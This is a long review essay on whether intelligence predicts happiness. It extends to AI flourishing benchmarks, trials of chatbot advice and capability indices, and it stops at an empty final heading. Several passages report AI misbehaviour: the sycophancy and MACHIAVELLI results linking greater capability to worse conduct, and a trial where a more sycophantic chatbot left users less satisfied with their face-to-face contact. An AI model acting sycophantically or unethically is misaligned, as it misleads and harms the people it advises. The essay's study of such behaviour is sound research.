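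Nobody has measured how much of the difference in people's well-being is due to skill, but temperament limits how large that share can be. Twin studies usually attribute 30 to 40% of the differences in well-being to genes. Dolan describes a review of 137 personality traits in which Kristina DeNeve and Harris Cooper (1998) found that being outgoing and emotionally stable mattered much more for happiness than intelligence did. A cheerful person may like her life without being good at running it. But genes could also affect skill at living, so we can't count the whole genetic share against Mastroianni.

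People also adapt, so the effect of a good decision on satisfaction may have faded by the time a researcher asks. But adaptation is often incomplete. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. Those who lost their jobs became less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they didn't return to their earlier level of satisfaction, even after finding work again. Skill at avoiding lasting harms such as unemployment should therefore be easier to detect in surveys than skill at getting promoted.

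### Comparison, other aims and measurement error

Some people judge their lives by comparing themselves with others, and intelligence may affect how they do it. Dolan describes a 2021 study by Pär Bjälkebring and Ellen Peters of thousands of Americans. Being good with numbers was associated with more satisfaction among people with high incomes and less among people with low incomes. Effects like these could largely cancel out when averaged across all incomes.

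Nikolaev and McGee found that happiness correlated more strongly with relative vocabulary (compared with people of the same age, sex and region) than with absolute vocabulary. This could help explain why, as Mastroianni also observes, people gained about 15 IQ points over the last generation but became no happier. If happiness depends on being ahead of others, nobody gains when everyone improves. But then clever people should be happier than their contemporaries, so this can't explain the low correlation between individuals unless clever people mostly compare themselves with each other. The flat trend is also weak evidence that intelligence doesn't affect happiness, because even if each 15 points of IQ raised satisfaction by 0.11 standard deviations, other changes over the same decades could easily have hidden the effect.

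A reader's reply below Mastroianni's essay makes a different objection, that many people care more about status, money or being a certain kind of person than about happiness. Someone who takes a stressful job to become a surgeon hasn't failed to solve her problem. To test whether intelligence helps people get what they want, researchers would have to ask each person about their aims and check years later how far they had achieved them, rather than survey everyone with the same question about happiness.

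Measurement error also weakens the correlations, but far too little to hide a strong one. The vocabulary test in the General Social Survey correlates at 0.71 with general intelligence, according to Discover. If the true correlation between intelligence and happiness were 0.5, it would appear as only 0.06 if the happiness question had a reliability of about 0.03, meaning the answers were almost entirely noise. Answers to such questions are much more consistent than that.

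### Whether anyone can be good at well-being

All of this assumes that well-being is something a person can be good or bad at. Veenhoven and Choi define happiness as enjoyment of one's life as a whole, and point out that a person's appraisal of life is a different kind of thing from a mental ability. One can turn this into an objection to the whole test. People exercise a capacity by doing something, such as adding numbers or playing chess, whereas well-being is a condition they are in, like being warm or rested. Nobody is good at being warm, so it would be odd to say that intelligence fails to cover warmth, and the same would be true of well-being.

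If this is right, a low correlation between intelligence and happiness is not evidence for or against the scope claim. Mastroianni asks why clever people aren't happier. The answer could then involve circumstances such as their jobs, without requiring a second kind of problem-solving skill.

But some people are good at keeping warm. They choose a house with thick walls, notice draughts and put on a coat before they get cold. Similarly, some people are better than others at choosing a partner, looking after a friend or calming down before they send an angry letter. These skills affect well-being, even if well-being isn't itself a skill. So the useful question is how far each skill depends on general intelligence and how much it contributes to well-being.

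Aristotle would reject the comparison with warmth. He thought that living well was an activity that people can be better or worse at, and that a pleasant condition wasn't enough. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor test of how well someone lives, because a person can be satisfied with a life she is living badly.

Some direct evidence links choosing well to how people's lives go. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested 360 adults on skills such as judging risks consistently and ignoring money already spent. They also asked the adults whether they had experienced various bad outcomes, from missing a flight to going to jail. People who did better on the tests reported fewer bad outcomes, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability and social background.

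This is evidence for a decision-making skill that intelligence tests only partly measure. But the decision tests have right answers, so their problems are well-defined by Mastroianni's standard, and being good at some well-defined problems does seem to help people outside the test. The study also provides more evidence about avoiding disasters than about choosing whether to become a dentist or a dancer.

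### Gopnik on care

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that care requires a distinct kind of intelligence. In her view, there is no single general intelligence because different kinds of thinking make conflicting demands. Children explore by trying things that have no obvious use, adults exploit what they know to get what they want, and people caring for someone else use their abilities to serve that person's needs and goals.

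In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023), Gopnik argues that care doesn't fit the usual picture of rational agents who pursue their own interests or trade favours with equals. Parents give a baby far more than they can expect to get back. They also aim to make the child independent, which means helping her form goals of her own that they may not share. A parent who got a teenager to do exactly what the parent wanted would have failed in an important way.

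This makes care a clear example of a poorly defined problem. In chess the goal is fixed before the game begins, but a carer has to discover the other person's goals, which change partly because of the care. Mastroianni makes a similar point using the example of his grandmother, who can't work the input button on her TV remote but knows how to raise a family of people who love one another.

The studies of happiness can also miss the benefits of care, because they compare each person's ability with that same person's well-being. Much of the benefit of a grandmother's skill goes to her children and grandchildren. If intelligence makes people better or worse at caring for others, the effect could be large and hardly appear in the carers' own answers about their well-being.

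Gopnik gives good reasons to think that care is a different kind of task, but performance on different tasks can still be correlated, as it was for French and mathematics among Spearman's schoolboys. To show that skill at care is separate, researchers would need to measure it and find that it correlates only weakly with test scores. Developmental psychologists already film parents with their babies and rate how well the parents notice and respond to the babies' signals. Comparing these ratings with the parents' test scores, and with how the children fare later, would be a fairer test of Gopnik's claim than asking the parents if they are happy.

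### Emotional intelligence by questionnaire and by test

Emotional intelligence usually means skill at recognising, understanding and managing one's own and other people's emotions. In one kind of measure, people rate their own skill in a questionnaire. In an ability test, they do tasks such as naming the emotion on a face or choosing the best way to calm someone down, and an examiner scores their answers against a key.

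The results depend heavily on which kind of measure researchers use. *Are emotionally intelligent people happier?*, a meta-analysis of 62 studies with 29,922 people in Chinese culture, reports these correlations with well-being:

| Measure of emotional intelligence | Correlation with well-being |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires that mix emotional skills with other traits | 0.49 |
| Questionnaires about emotional skills alone | 0.32 |
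| Ability tests | 0.08 |

Other reviews show a similar pattern. Llamas-Díaz, Cabello and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis*, found correlations of 0.27 to 0.42 for questionnaires among adolescents. Tyler Robinson and Ethan Zell (2026) combined 62 meta-analyses covering over a million people and found an overall correlation of 0.28 between emotional intelligence and flourishing, defined broadly to include mental health and success at work. Petrova (2026), in *Massive review confirms the connection between emotional intelligence and human flourishing*, reports that the link was weaker for ability tests and strongest when people rated both their emotional skills and their own flourishing. The large sample doesn't remove this dependence on self-ratings. Davis and Mahoney (2026), in *A meta-synthesis of emotional intelligence research*, warn that nobody had critically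 examined the quality of reviews in this field.

People who think well of themselves will tend to give favourable answers on both questionnaires. If this tendency had a loading of 0.5 on each, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.25 between them. Veenhoven and Choi noticed a similar pattern with ordinary intelligence. People who believe they are intelligent tend to be happier, even though people with high test scores are not. A person's belief that she handles emotions well may also help her enjoy life, but that benefit would come from her confidence rather than her ability.

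The questionnaires also overlap with personality. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017) combined data on 36,268 people and extracted a general factor of personality, which summarizes what traits such as being outgoing, calm and conscientious have in common. This factor correlated at 0.85 with questionnaire measures of emotional intelligence, but at 0.28 with ability tests of it. The questionnaires may therefore correlate highly with well-being largely because outgoing, calm people are happier.

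Ability tests are better evidence of skill, but they resemble ordinary intelligence tests. In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (2014), Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave 688 students 15 tests of ordinary mental abilities and six of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. In a model that fitted the data adequately, the emotional tests formed a broad ability with a loading of 0.80 on the general factor, so the general factor explained 64% of the variance in that ability. MacCann and colleagues proposed adding emotional intelligence to the standard model of human abilities, alongside others such as visual processing.

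Scores on single tests overlap much less. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.25 between cognitive ability and ability tests of emotional intelligence. The loading of 0.80 applies only to what the six emotional tests have in common, so a person can do noticeably better on one of them than her general ability predicts.

School results are consistent with this. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 42,529 students by MacCann and colleagues, quoted in Inverse, emotional intelligence correlated with academic performance at 0.24 when researchers used ability tests and at 0.12 when students rated themselves. For well-being, self-ratings show the stronger correlation. Ability tests of emotional intelligence, like IQ tests, seem to predict school results better than they predict happiness.

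Mastroianni could reply that he would expect these results, because writing an answer key turns an emotional problem into a well-defined one. Choosing the best of four ways to calm an angry colleague is a different task from calming her. But one would also expect these results if no skill had much effect on satisfaction.

Some evidence on managing emotions suggests the opposite. Dolan describes a 2018 study of working adults in which Ana Altaras Dimitrijević and colleagues found that academic intelligence supported psychological well-being only indirectly, through social and economic status, and that the ability to manage one's emotions was the strongest predictor of well-being. Averages across all emotional skills could hide this, since recognising a stranger's expression probably matters less for one's own life than calming down after bad news.

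### Wise reasoning

Researchers can also score how people reason about a problem that has no agreed answer. Igor Grossmann and colleagues did this in *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), using a random sample of American adults. Participants read accounts of conflicts between social groups and between individuals, and discussed how each might develop. Raters scored how far participants considered other points of view, recognised the limits of what they knew, allowed for change and looked for a compromise. Participants could score highly whichever side they favoured.

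People who reasoned more wisely by this standard were more satisfied with their lives, had fewer negative feelings and better relationships, and lived longer. The link with well-being remained after the researchers adjusted for verbal ability, personality, and social and economic background. Intelligence was unrelated to well-being in the same sample.

This study gives Mastroianni the best direct support of the studies described here. Its problems were poorly defined, and raters scored the responses, so participants' high opinions of themselves couldn't inflate the result. But it is only one correlational study, and contented people may simply find it easier to be patient with both sides of a quarrel. Grossmann and colleagues also had to decide which habits of reasoning count as wise, and someone who values loyalty or quick action might have chosen different ones.

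How well people reason about others' conflicts may not predict how well they handle their own. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Grossmann and Ethan Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's troubles than about the same troubles in their own relationships. The difference disappeared when they thought about their own troubles from an outsider's point of view. If wisdom changes that much with point of view, it depends partly on how a person approaches a problem, not only on a fixed capacity.

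Wise reasoning may also overlap with emotional intelligence. Schneider, Nusbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional intelligence predicts wise reasoning*, found a link between them in two studies, although the first had only 99 participants. Skills at poorly defined problems may therefore form a positive manifold of their own. A researcher could test this by giving the same people an ordinary intelligence test and tasks in choosing, caring, managing emotions and settling conflicts. If Mastroianni is right, the new tasks would correlate more strongly with one another than with the test. If they correlated with neither, "skill at poorly defined problems" would be only a name for many separate skills.

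## Testing AI systems on well-being and other questions without an agreed answer

A test of whether an AI system is good at well-being could measure how well it answers questions about the subject, or whether people's lives go better after they use it. Both are tests of capability, because a system can answer questions and help people well or badly. The system's own well-being, if it has any, would be a condition rather than a capability, and a model might be miserable and still give excellent advice. Its statements about itself would be poor evidence either way, because a developer can train a model to say that it is content or that it feels nothing. A researcher could test whether a system is good at looking after its own well-being, but would first have to know what is good for it.

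A model's ability to answer questions should also be tested separately from its ability to help people. A model can list the foods that lower blood pressure without changing what anyone eats. Whether it helps depends partly on what users tell it, whether they follow its advice, and whether any advice could have made a difference.

### A benchmark for flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests AI systems' answers across seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The benchmark builds on the work of Tyler VanderWeele, director of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, who defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component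 of it, but Hilliard and colleagues added faith, partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture.

The model being tested answers 1,229 questions. More than three quarters have an answer key, and most of these come from existing benchmarks and professional exams. Among the questions with a key, for instance, those on meaning are academic philosophy questions, and those on health cover anatomy, nutrition and medicine. The rest ask for advice, such as how to divide up retirement savings.

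Other language models mark the advice, each playing an expert in one dimension. A judge answers yes-or-no questions from a list of 25, such as whether the response is actionable, and each answer carries a weight. The benchmark scales the total so that the maximum of 32.5 becomes 100 and a total of 26 becomes 80. A response that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, and any total below zero counts as zero. Judges for the other dimensions also mark the response if they rate it as relevant to theirs. For example, if advice on retirement savings suggests talking to one's family, the relationships judge also marks it.

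Each dimension therefore has three scores, and the benchmark takes their geometric mean:

dimension score = ³√(answer-key score × advice score × score from other dimensions' questions)

OpenAI's o3, for example, got 74, 43 and 25 for faith, which combine to 43. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

Of the 28 models, o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100, and the average was 60. Hilliard and colleagues set 90 as the threshold for strong support of flourishing, though they call it somewhat arbitrary. Faith was the weakest dimension, with an average of 35, and finances the strongest, with 81. Without the faith dimension, o3 would have scored 78.

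The ranking depends far more on the answer key than on the advice. These are averages over the seven dimensions, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Answer-key questions | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52 | 68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 68 |

Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion parameters and did about as well on the answer key as someone guessing among four options, but its advice got a higher average mark than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It seems more likely that the judges rewarded features that any fluent answer has than that tiny models give good advice. One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, also performed poorly on the benchmark.

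The rubric may also favour the wrong kind of advice. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that people and chatbots are both far more likely to suggest doing something extra than giving something up, which can leave people feeling overwhelmed. A judge who awards points for actionable answers could easily encourage advice that adds tasks.

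The answer key also has problems. The character questions ask which of two short stories describes something clearly wrong, and they have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. Eleven of the 28 models scored less than that, which suggests a fault in the marking or in the form of the models' answers. These low scores had a large effect on the results. The judges gave o3-mini about 85 for character, but its score of 11 on the answer-key questions reduced its overall character result to 43.

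### The same questions marked by Christian criteria

Any rubric for advice on how to live contains a view of what a good life is. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* by scoring 20 models twice on the same 807 questions. One rubric was meant to suit people of many outlooks. The other was used with judges to match, and gave credit for advice grounded in the Bible and in beliefs the main Christian traditions share.

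One question comes from a person struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model replied that forgiveness can help the person heal, and suggested keeping a journal or seeing a therapist. This answer scored well under the general rubric but badly under the Christian one, which treats forgiveness as something people owe one another because God has forgiven them. An answer that cited a Bible verse and suggested prayer scored high.

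Every model scored lower under the Christian rubric, and the average fell from 78 to 61. The average for faith fell by 31 points but the average for health fell by only 5, probably because Christians and non-Christians want much the same from medical advice. The ranking also changed. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first under the general rubric, with 85, but tied for eighth under the Christian one, with 63. Qwen3 moved up to first even though its score fell from 83 to 70.

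Across all 20 models, the two sets of scores still correlate at 0.94, or 0.88 without the weakest model, partly because both include the same answer-key questions. The choice of rubric therefore matters little for telling a weak model from a strong one, but it can change which of the leading models ranks first.

Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models have a worldview of their own, which they call "procedural secularism": the models avoid religious claims and favour personal choice and the language of therapy. The results show only how models answer by default. Skytland and colleagues acknowledge that models can write from a Christian point of view when asked, so a user who mentions her faith might get an answer that scores well under the Christian rubric.

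Revising the test also changed the scores, even under the general rubric. Between the two studies, the developers cut the number of questions from 1,229 to 807 and increased the share that ask for advice. All five models that appear in both studies gained between 12 and 15 points, with o3 rising from 72 to 84. The models had probably changed little, so a reader comparing scores from 2025 and 2026 could mistake the effect of the new questions for an improvement in the models.

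*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support flourishing, but that users and communities should decide what flourishing means to them. Otherwise, a system could push people towards values they never chose because its developer thinks those values are good for them. If this argument is right, one flourishing score can't serve everyone. An evaluator would have to mark each answer against the aims of the person who asked, and two people could reasonably want different answers to the same question.

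### Emotional-intelligence tests

Language models do very well on tests of emotional intelligence that have an answer key. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, on five tests that psychologists use on people. The models took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. They averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that first validated the tests. Guessing would average about 27%.

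The models were compared mostly with students and online workers, not skilled counsellors. The questions for at least some of the tests were publicly available, so the models may have seen them in training. But ChatGPT-4 could also write new questions. When 467 people took both versions, the new tests were about as difficult as the originals, and scores on the two correlated at 0.46. Memorised answers alone seem unlikely to explain this.

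One of the test's 20 questions describes a colleague who has just lost his job and starts to cry ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The test-taker chooses among five responses, such as listening until the colleague calms down or postponing the conversation to another day. The answer key comes from a theory of conflict management, which specifies when to accommodate someone, compromise, collaborate, compete or avoid the matter. Each strategy is the correct answer to four questions.

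Again, the answer key makes a poorly defined problem well defined. With a real colleague, the test-taker would have to notice that something was wrong, remember what the colleague is like and decide how much the meeting matters. The test settles all of this in advance, so the test-taker only has to work out what the theory recommends. A model trained on a lot of psychology has a good chance of getting that right.

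Another of the tests concerns the test-taker's own emotions. It describes a boss who complains after the test-taker has finished an important project, and asks what the test-taker would think. Answers lose marks for brooding or blaming the boss and gain them for remembering the client's praise. People can know the better strategies without using them, but psychologists give them the test because those who know the strategies may also tend to use them. Nobody has shown that a language model has any irritation to manage, so its score is evidence only of its knowledge.

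### Which ethics and safety scores rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, an earlier study of safety benchmarks, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) also found a gap between knowing the right answer and acting on it. They examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary ones don't. If they don't, a developer could train a larger model and advertise the resulting gain as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

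Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first principal component explained 71% of the variance, and they used it to give each model a capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, with the safest first, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Some of the results were:

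| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what most people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by an AI model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
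| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like two more capability benchmarks. Both test what a model knows. But more capable models behaved worse in the text-based games and in conversations with opinionated users, which test what a model does.

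Ren and colleagues describe these negative correlations as low, but −0.67 is a strong relationship. Capability predicted sycophancy about as well as it predicted popularity in Chatbot Arena, though the correlation had the opposite sign. The correlations for bias are less informative, because with only 26 models, a value of 0.33 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

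All of these models are now old, but the flourishing benchmark allows a rough repeat with somewhat newer ones. Hilliard and colleagues published scores for 27 models on both the answer-key questions and the advice. The models' average scores on the two correlate at about 0.3, or 0.46 without the two smallest models. Again, knowledge doesn't seem to predict very well how a model handles a person's problem, unless the AI judges couldn't tell good advice from bad.

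Human experts have also found that a stronger model can give worse advice. In two studies in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a total of 210 experts compared language models' advice about well-being with the most popular answers on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and rated it warmer and more effective. But GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. That exception is only weak evidence that developers can break the link between capability and sycophancy that Ren and colleagues found, because two models are too few to show a trend.

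### What happens to people who take the advice

Showing that advice helps people takes a randomised trial, because experts can rate advice highly even if it helps no one. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025).

Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. The chatbot had eight versions, which differed in whether they had instructions to be especially careful, whether they gave specific suggestions and whether they could see personal details about the participant. A control group talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies. Everyone answered questionnaires about mood and well-being before the conversation, straight afterwards and two to three weeks later.

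At the last session, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions while talking with the chatbot about hobbies. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% did what GPT-4o had suggested.

The advice didn't make them happier than the control group. Right after the conversation, their well-being was 0.09 points lower, on a combined scale where people typically differ by about one point. Two to three weeks later it was 0.02 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better, so any lasting benefit over talking about hobbies is probably small. Chatbots that could see personal details did slightly better than those that couldn't, but no better than the hobby conversations.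 In every group, about 6 to 8% of people developed signs of depression or anxiety that met a clinical threshold or became noticeably worse.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. But the same was true, if anything more strongly, of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to make changes, and their mood might have improved anyway.

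The trial is strong evidence about one conversation with one model, but it can't show that GPT-4o gives bad advice. Talking about a failing marriage for 20 minutes will make many people feel worse, even if the adviser is wise. A sensible career decision may take years to improve someone's well-being. The trial also had no human advisers. If a good counsellor wouldn't have raised people's well-being in 20 minutes either, the result reflects how hard well-being is to change. Because the control group also used a chatbot, the trial can't compare talking to an AI with not talking to one.

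Some trials have found benefits. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt happier after three five-minute conversations with a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal. This was an effect on mood in the moment, and in the British trial that kind of effect had disappeared by the follow-up. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app built to improve well-being in a six-week trial at American universities. Students who used it reported more positive feelings and a steeper fall in loneliness than those who did not. The app's chatbot leads users into short exercises based on psychological research, so the exercises may account for much of the benefit.

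Longer use of a general chatbot looks less promising. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which some people spent a month talking to a model designed to seek a relationship with them. The conversations had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health, with intervals that excluded any effect above about 0.1 standard deviations. However, emotional health was relatively worse after regular conversations about emotional topics, but not after a single conversation.

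A chatbot that people like can also do harm. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a three-week trial in which people who used a more sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their face-to-face contact and more likely to return to the chatbot. A developer who judged success by how often people returned would have preferred the more sycophantic version.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and found that these conversations can influence how willing people say they are to seek advice from other people. Participants also came to see the chatbot as closer and more useful, mainly because they kept using it and less because it knew anything about them. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without one.

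### Mastroianni's forecast about AI

In his 2023 essay for Experimental History, Mastroianni predicted that AI would eventually outperform people at every well-defined problem, but he wrote that "for poorly defined problems, AI is hopeless". The emotional-intelligence results fit the first prediction, because the tests had answer keys and the models beat the people. He gave two reasons for the second prediction, which is harder to judge.

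One argument is that developers have to give an AI system data to learn from, and choosing the data means defining the problem. This describes a program that learns chess well. It fits language models less well, because their developers collect text on almost everything, including much that people have written about grief, friendship and boredom, without first deciding what problem each piece should help solve.

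His other reason is that a language model that seems to be writing a film script is really predicting the next word, which is a well-defined problem. But this describes how the program works, not what people can do with the result. A counsellor's brain cells also follow fixed physical laws, yet her client's grief is still not a well-defined problem, and she can still help.

If "hopeless" means that AI can't give useful advice, the forecast is already wrong. Experts preferred models' advice on people's questions about their own lives to the answers that Reddit users had voted for. If "hopeless" means that AI can't improve people's lives, the evidence is mixed. A single conversation with GPT-4o had no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies, but an app designed for the purpose seems to have helped students for at least six weeks.

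Mastroianni also doubted that an AI system could realise when everyone is thinking about a question in the wrong way, which none of these studies tests. He imagined a system in ancient Greece that had learned everything people then knew. If asked how to land on the moon, it would reply that the moon is a god. People seeking advice sometimes need to be told that they are asking the wrong question. A man who asks how to win back his wife may need to hear that he should stop trying, and a sycophantic model is unlikely to tell him.

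More evidence alone can't settle the forecast either, because testing it requires a criterion for whether an AI system has solved a poorly defined problem. A defender of the forecast can say that any such criterion makes the problem well-defined. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people who face a hard choice to a chatbot, a human adviser or no help, and asking them a year later to judge the outcome by their own aims.

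## Deciding when a single capability score for AI is good enough

Whether a capability index is good enough depends on the decision it is used for, because two models with the same score can differ a great deal at a particular task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes a leaderboard, calculate their indices differently.

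### How Epoch AI computes its index

Few models have taken the same benchmarks, so a plain average of whatever scores exist would favour models that happened to take easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses their approach. For each model and benchmark,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

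- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1 and a capability one unit above the difficulty, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%.

Suppose the model scores 55%, which is 18 points below the prediction. A model needs a capability only 0.2 above the benchmark's difficulty to score 55%, so on this benchmark the model performs like one that is 0.8 units less capable. That is almost as large as the difference of about 0.9 between GPT-4o (1.77) and GPT-5 (2.65) in Ho and colleagues' estimates.

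A single capability score can hide a model's weakness on one benchmark if the model makes up for it on others. For example, if four benchmarks have the same slope and difficulty, a model that scores 73% on all of them gets a capability of 1, and so does a model that scores 79% on three and 55% on the fourth.

A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by adjusting them all until the squared differences between expected and actual scores are as small as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took different ones. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model C scores 50% on a hard one, and model B takes both, scoring 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one.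 If all slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, then A has a capability of 0 and B has a capability of 1. B's 27% puts the hard benchmark's difficulty at 2, so C has a capability of 2, two units above A, even though A and C never took the same benchmark.

This chain assumes that B is equally good at both kinds of task. If the hard benchmark used images and B was weak at reading them, B might score 12%. The estimates of the benchmark's difficulty and C's capability would then both rise to 3 because of B's weakness. Using many linking models reduces this problem, unless they share the weakness.

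Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks and uses a Bayesian model that gives a range of plausible values instead of the paper's single best estimates. It rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 165 isn't 10% more capable than one at 150. *General capability*, a forum post about such scales, compares this to temperature, where 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C.

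An index value means little until someone converts it back into scores on particular tasks. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, an index value of about 142. The same model scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

### What Epoch's number leaves out

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model, and they looked for patterns in what it doesn't capture. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimised their models for different things.

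Epoch AI has since made such differences easier to see. *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. A model that gets 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

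Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software than their general scores imply. The weakness in mathematics has nearly disappeared, and the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general scores. This analysis updates Burnham's finding of a "Claudiness" component but doesn't independently confirm it, because both use Epoch's data.

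Some omissions don't show up as shortfalls. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and many are unlike real work. The index leaves out speed and price, although both affect which model a company should buy. Near-duplicate benchmarks get extra weight, as they do in a factor analysis. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

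Still, the index predicts at least one outside measure well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to a set level. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating this "time horizon" to capability for about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average for every model, even though the time horizon comes from software tasks, so a benchmark on the same subject isn't always a better guide than the index. But some of these comparisons involve very few models, and part of the 85% reflects the fact that both measures have risen over the years.

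### A fixed weighted average

Artificial Analysis chooses its weights in advance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which has four categories worth 25% each:

| Category | Tasks and their share of the total |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Long business projects 15%, office automation 5%, questions about long documents 5% |
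| Coding | Changes to open-source software 15%, command-line tasks 10% |
| Science | Scientific command-line tasks 15%, research-level physics 10% |
| General | Factual knowledge 10%, avoiding invented answers 5%, very difficult questions from many fields 10% |

These weights are as open to dispute as any others, but they are the same for every model. In Ho and colleagues' method, a benchmark's influence on a model's capability score is proportional to α × p × (1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the model's expected score on it. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one with an expected score of 98% has about a thirteenth of the influence of one with an expected score of 50%. This weighting suits comparisons across many years, because old tests that every new model passes hardly affect the result. But it also means that a user can't easily say how much coding counted for a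 particular model.

A fixed average is easier to break into its parts. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists category scores for Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0: 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A firm whose work was four fifths knowledge work and one fifth coding could recalculate the model's score as 0.8 × 40.6 + 0.2 × 18.9, or 36.3. A physics laboratory would care much more about the science score.

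Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* similarly describes separate indices for fields such as law, finance and medicine, which weight each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field. This is a better starting point for a buyer in one of those fields, although how often a task comes up doesn't show how serious a mistake would be. A doctor may rarely need to find a drug allergy in a patient's notes, but missing one could be fatal.

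The weights also change between versions. Artificial Analysis's version 4.3, from September 2026, weighted agents and general at 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning at 20% each. Many of the tests changed as well, so a model's score from September is not directly comparable with a rival's score under version 5.

### How well one number predicts economic benchmarks

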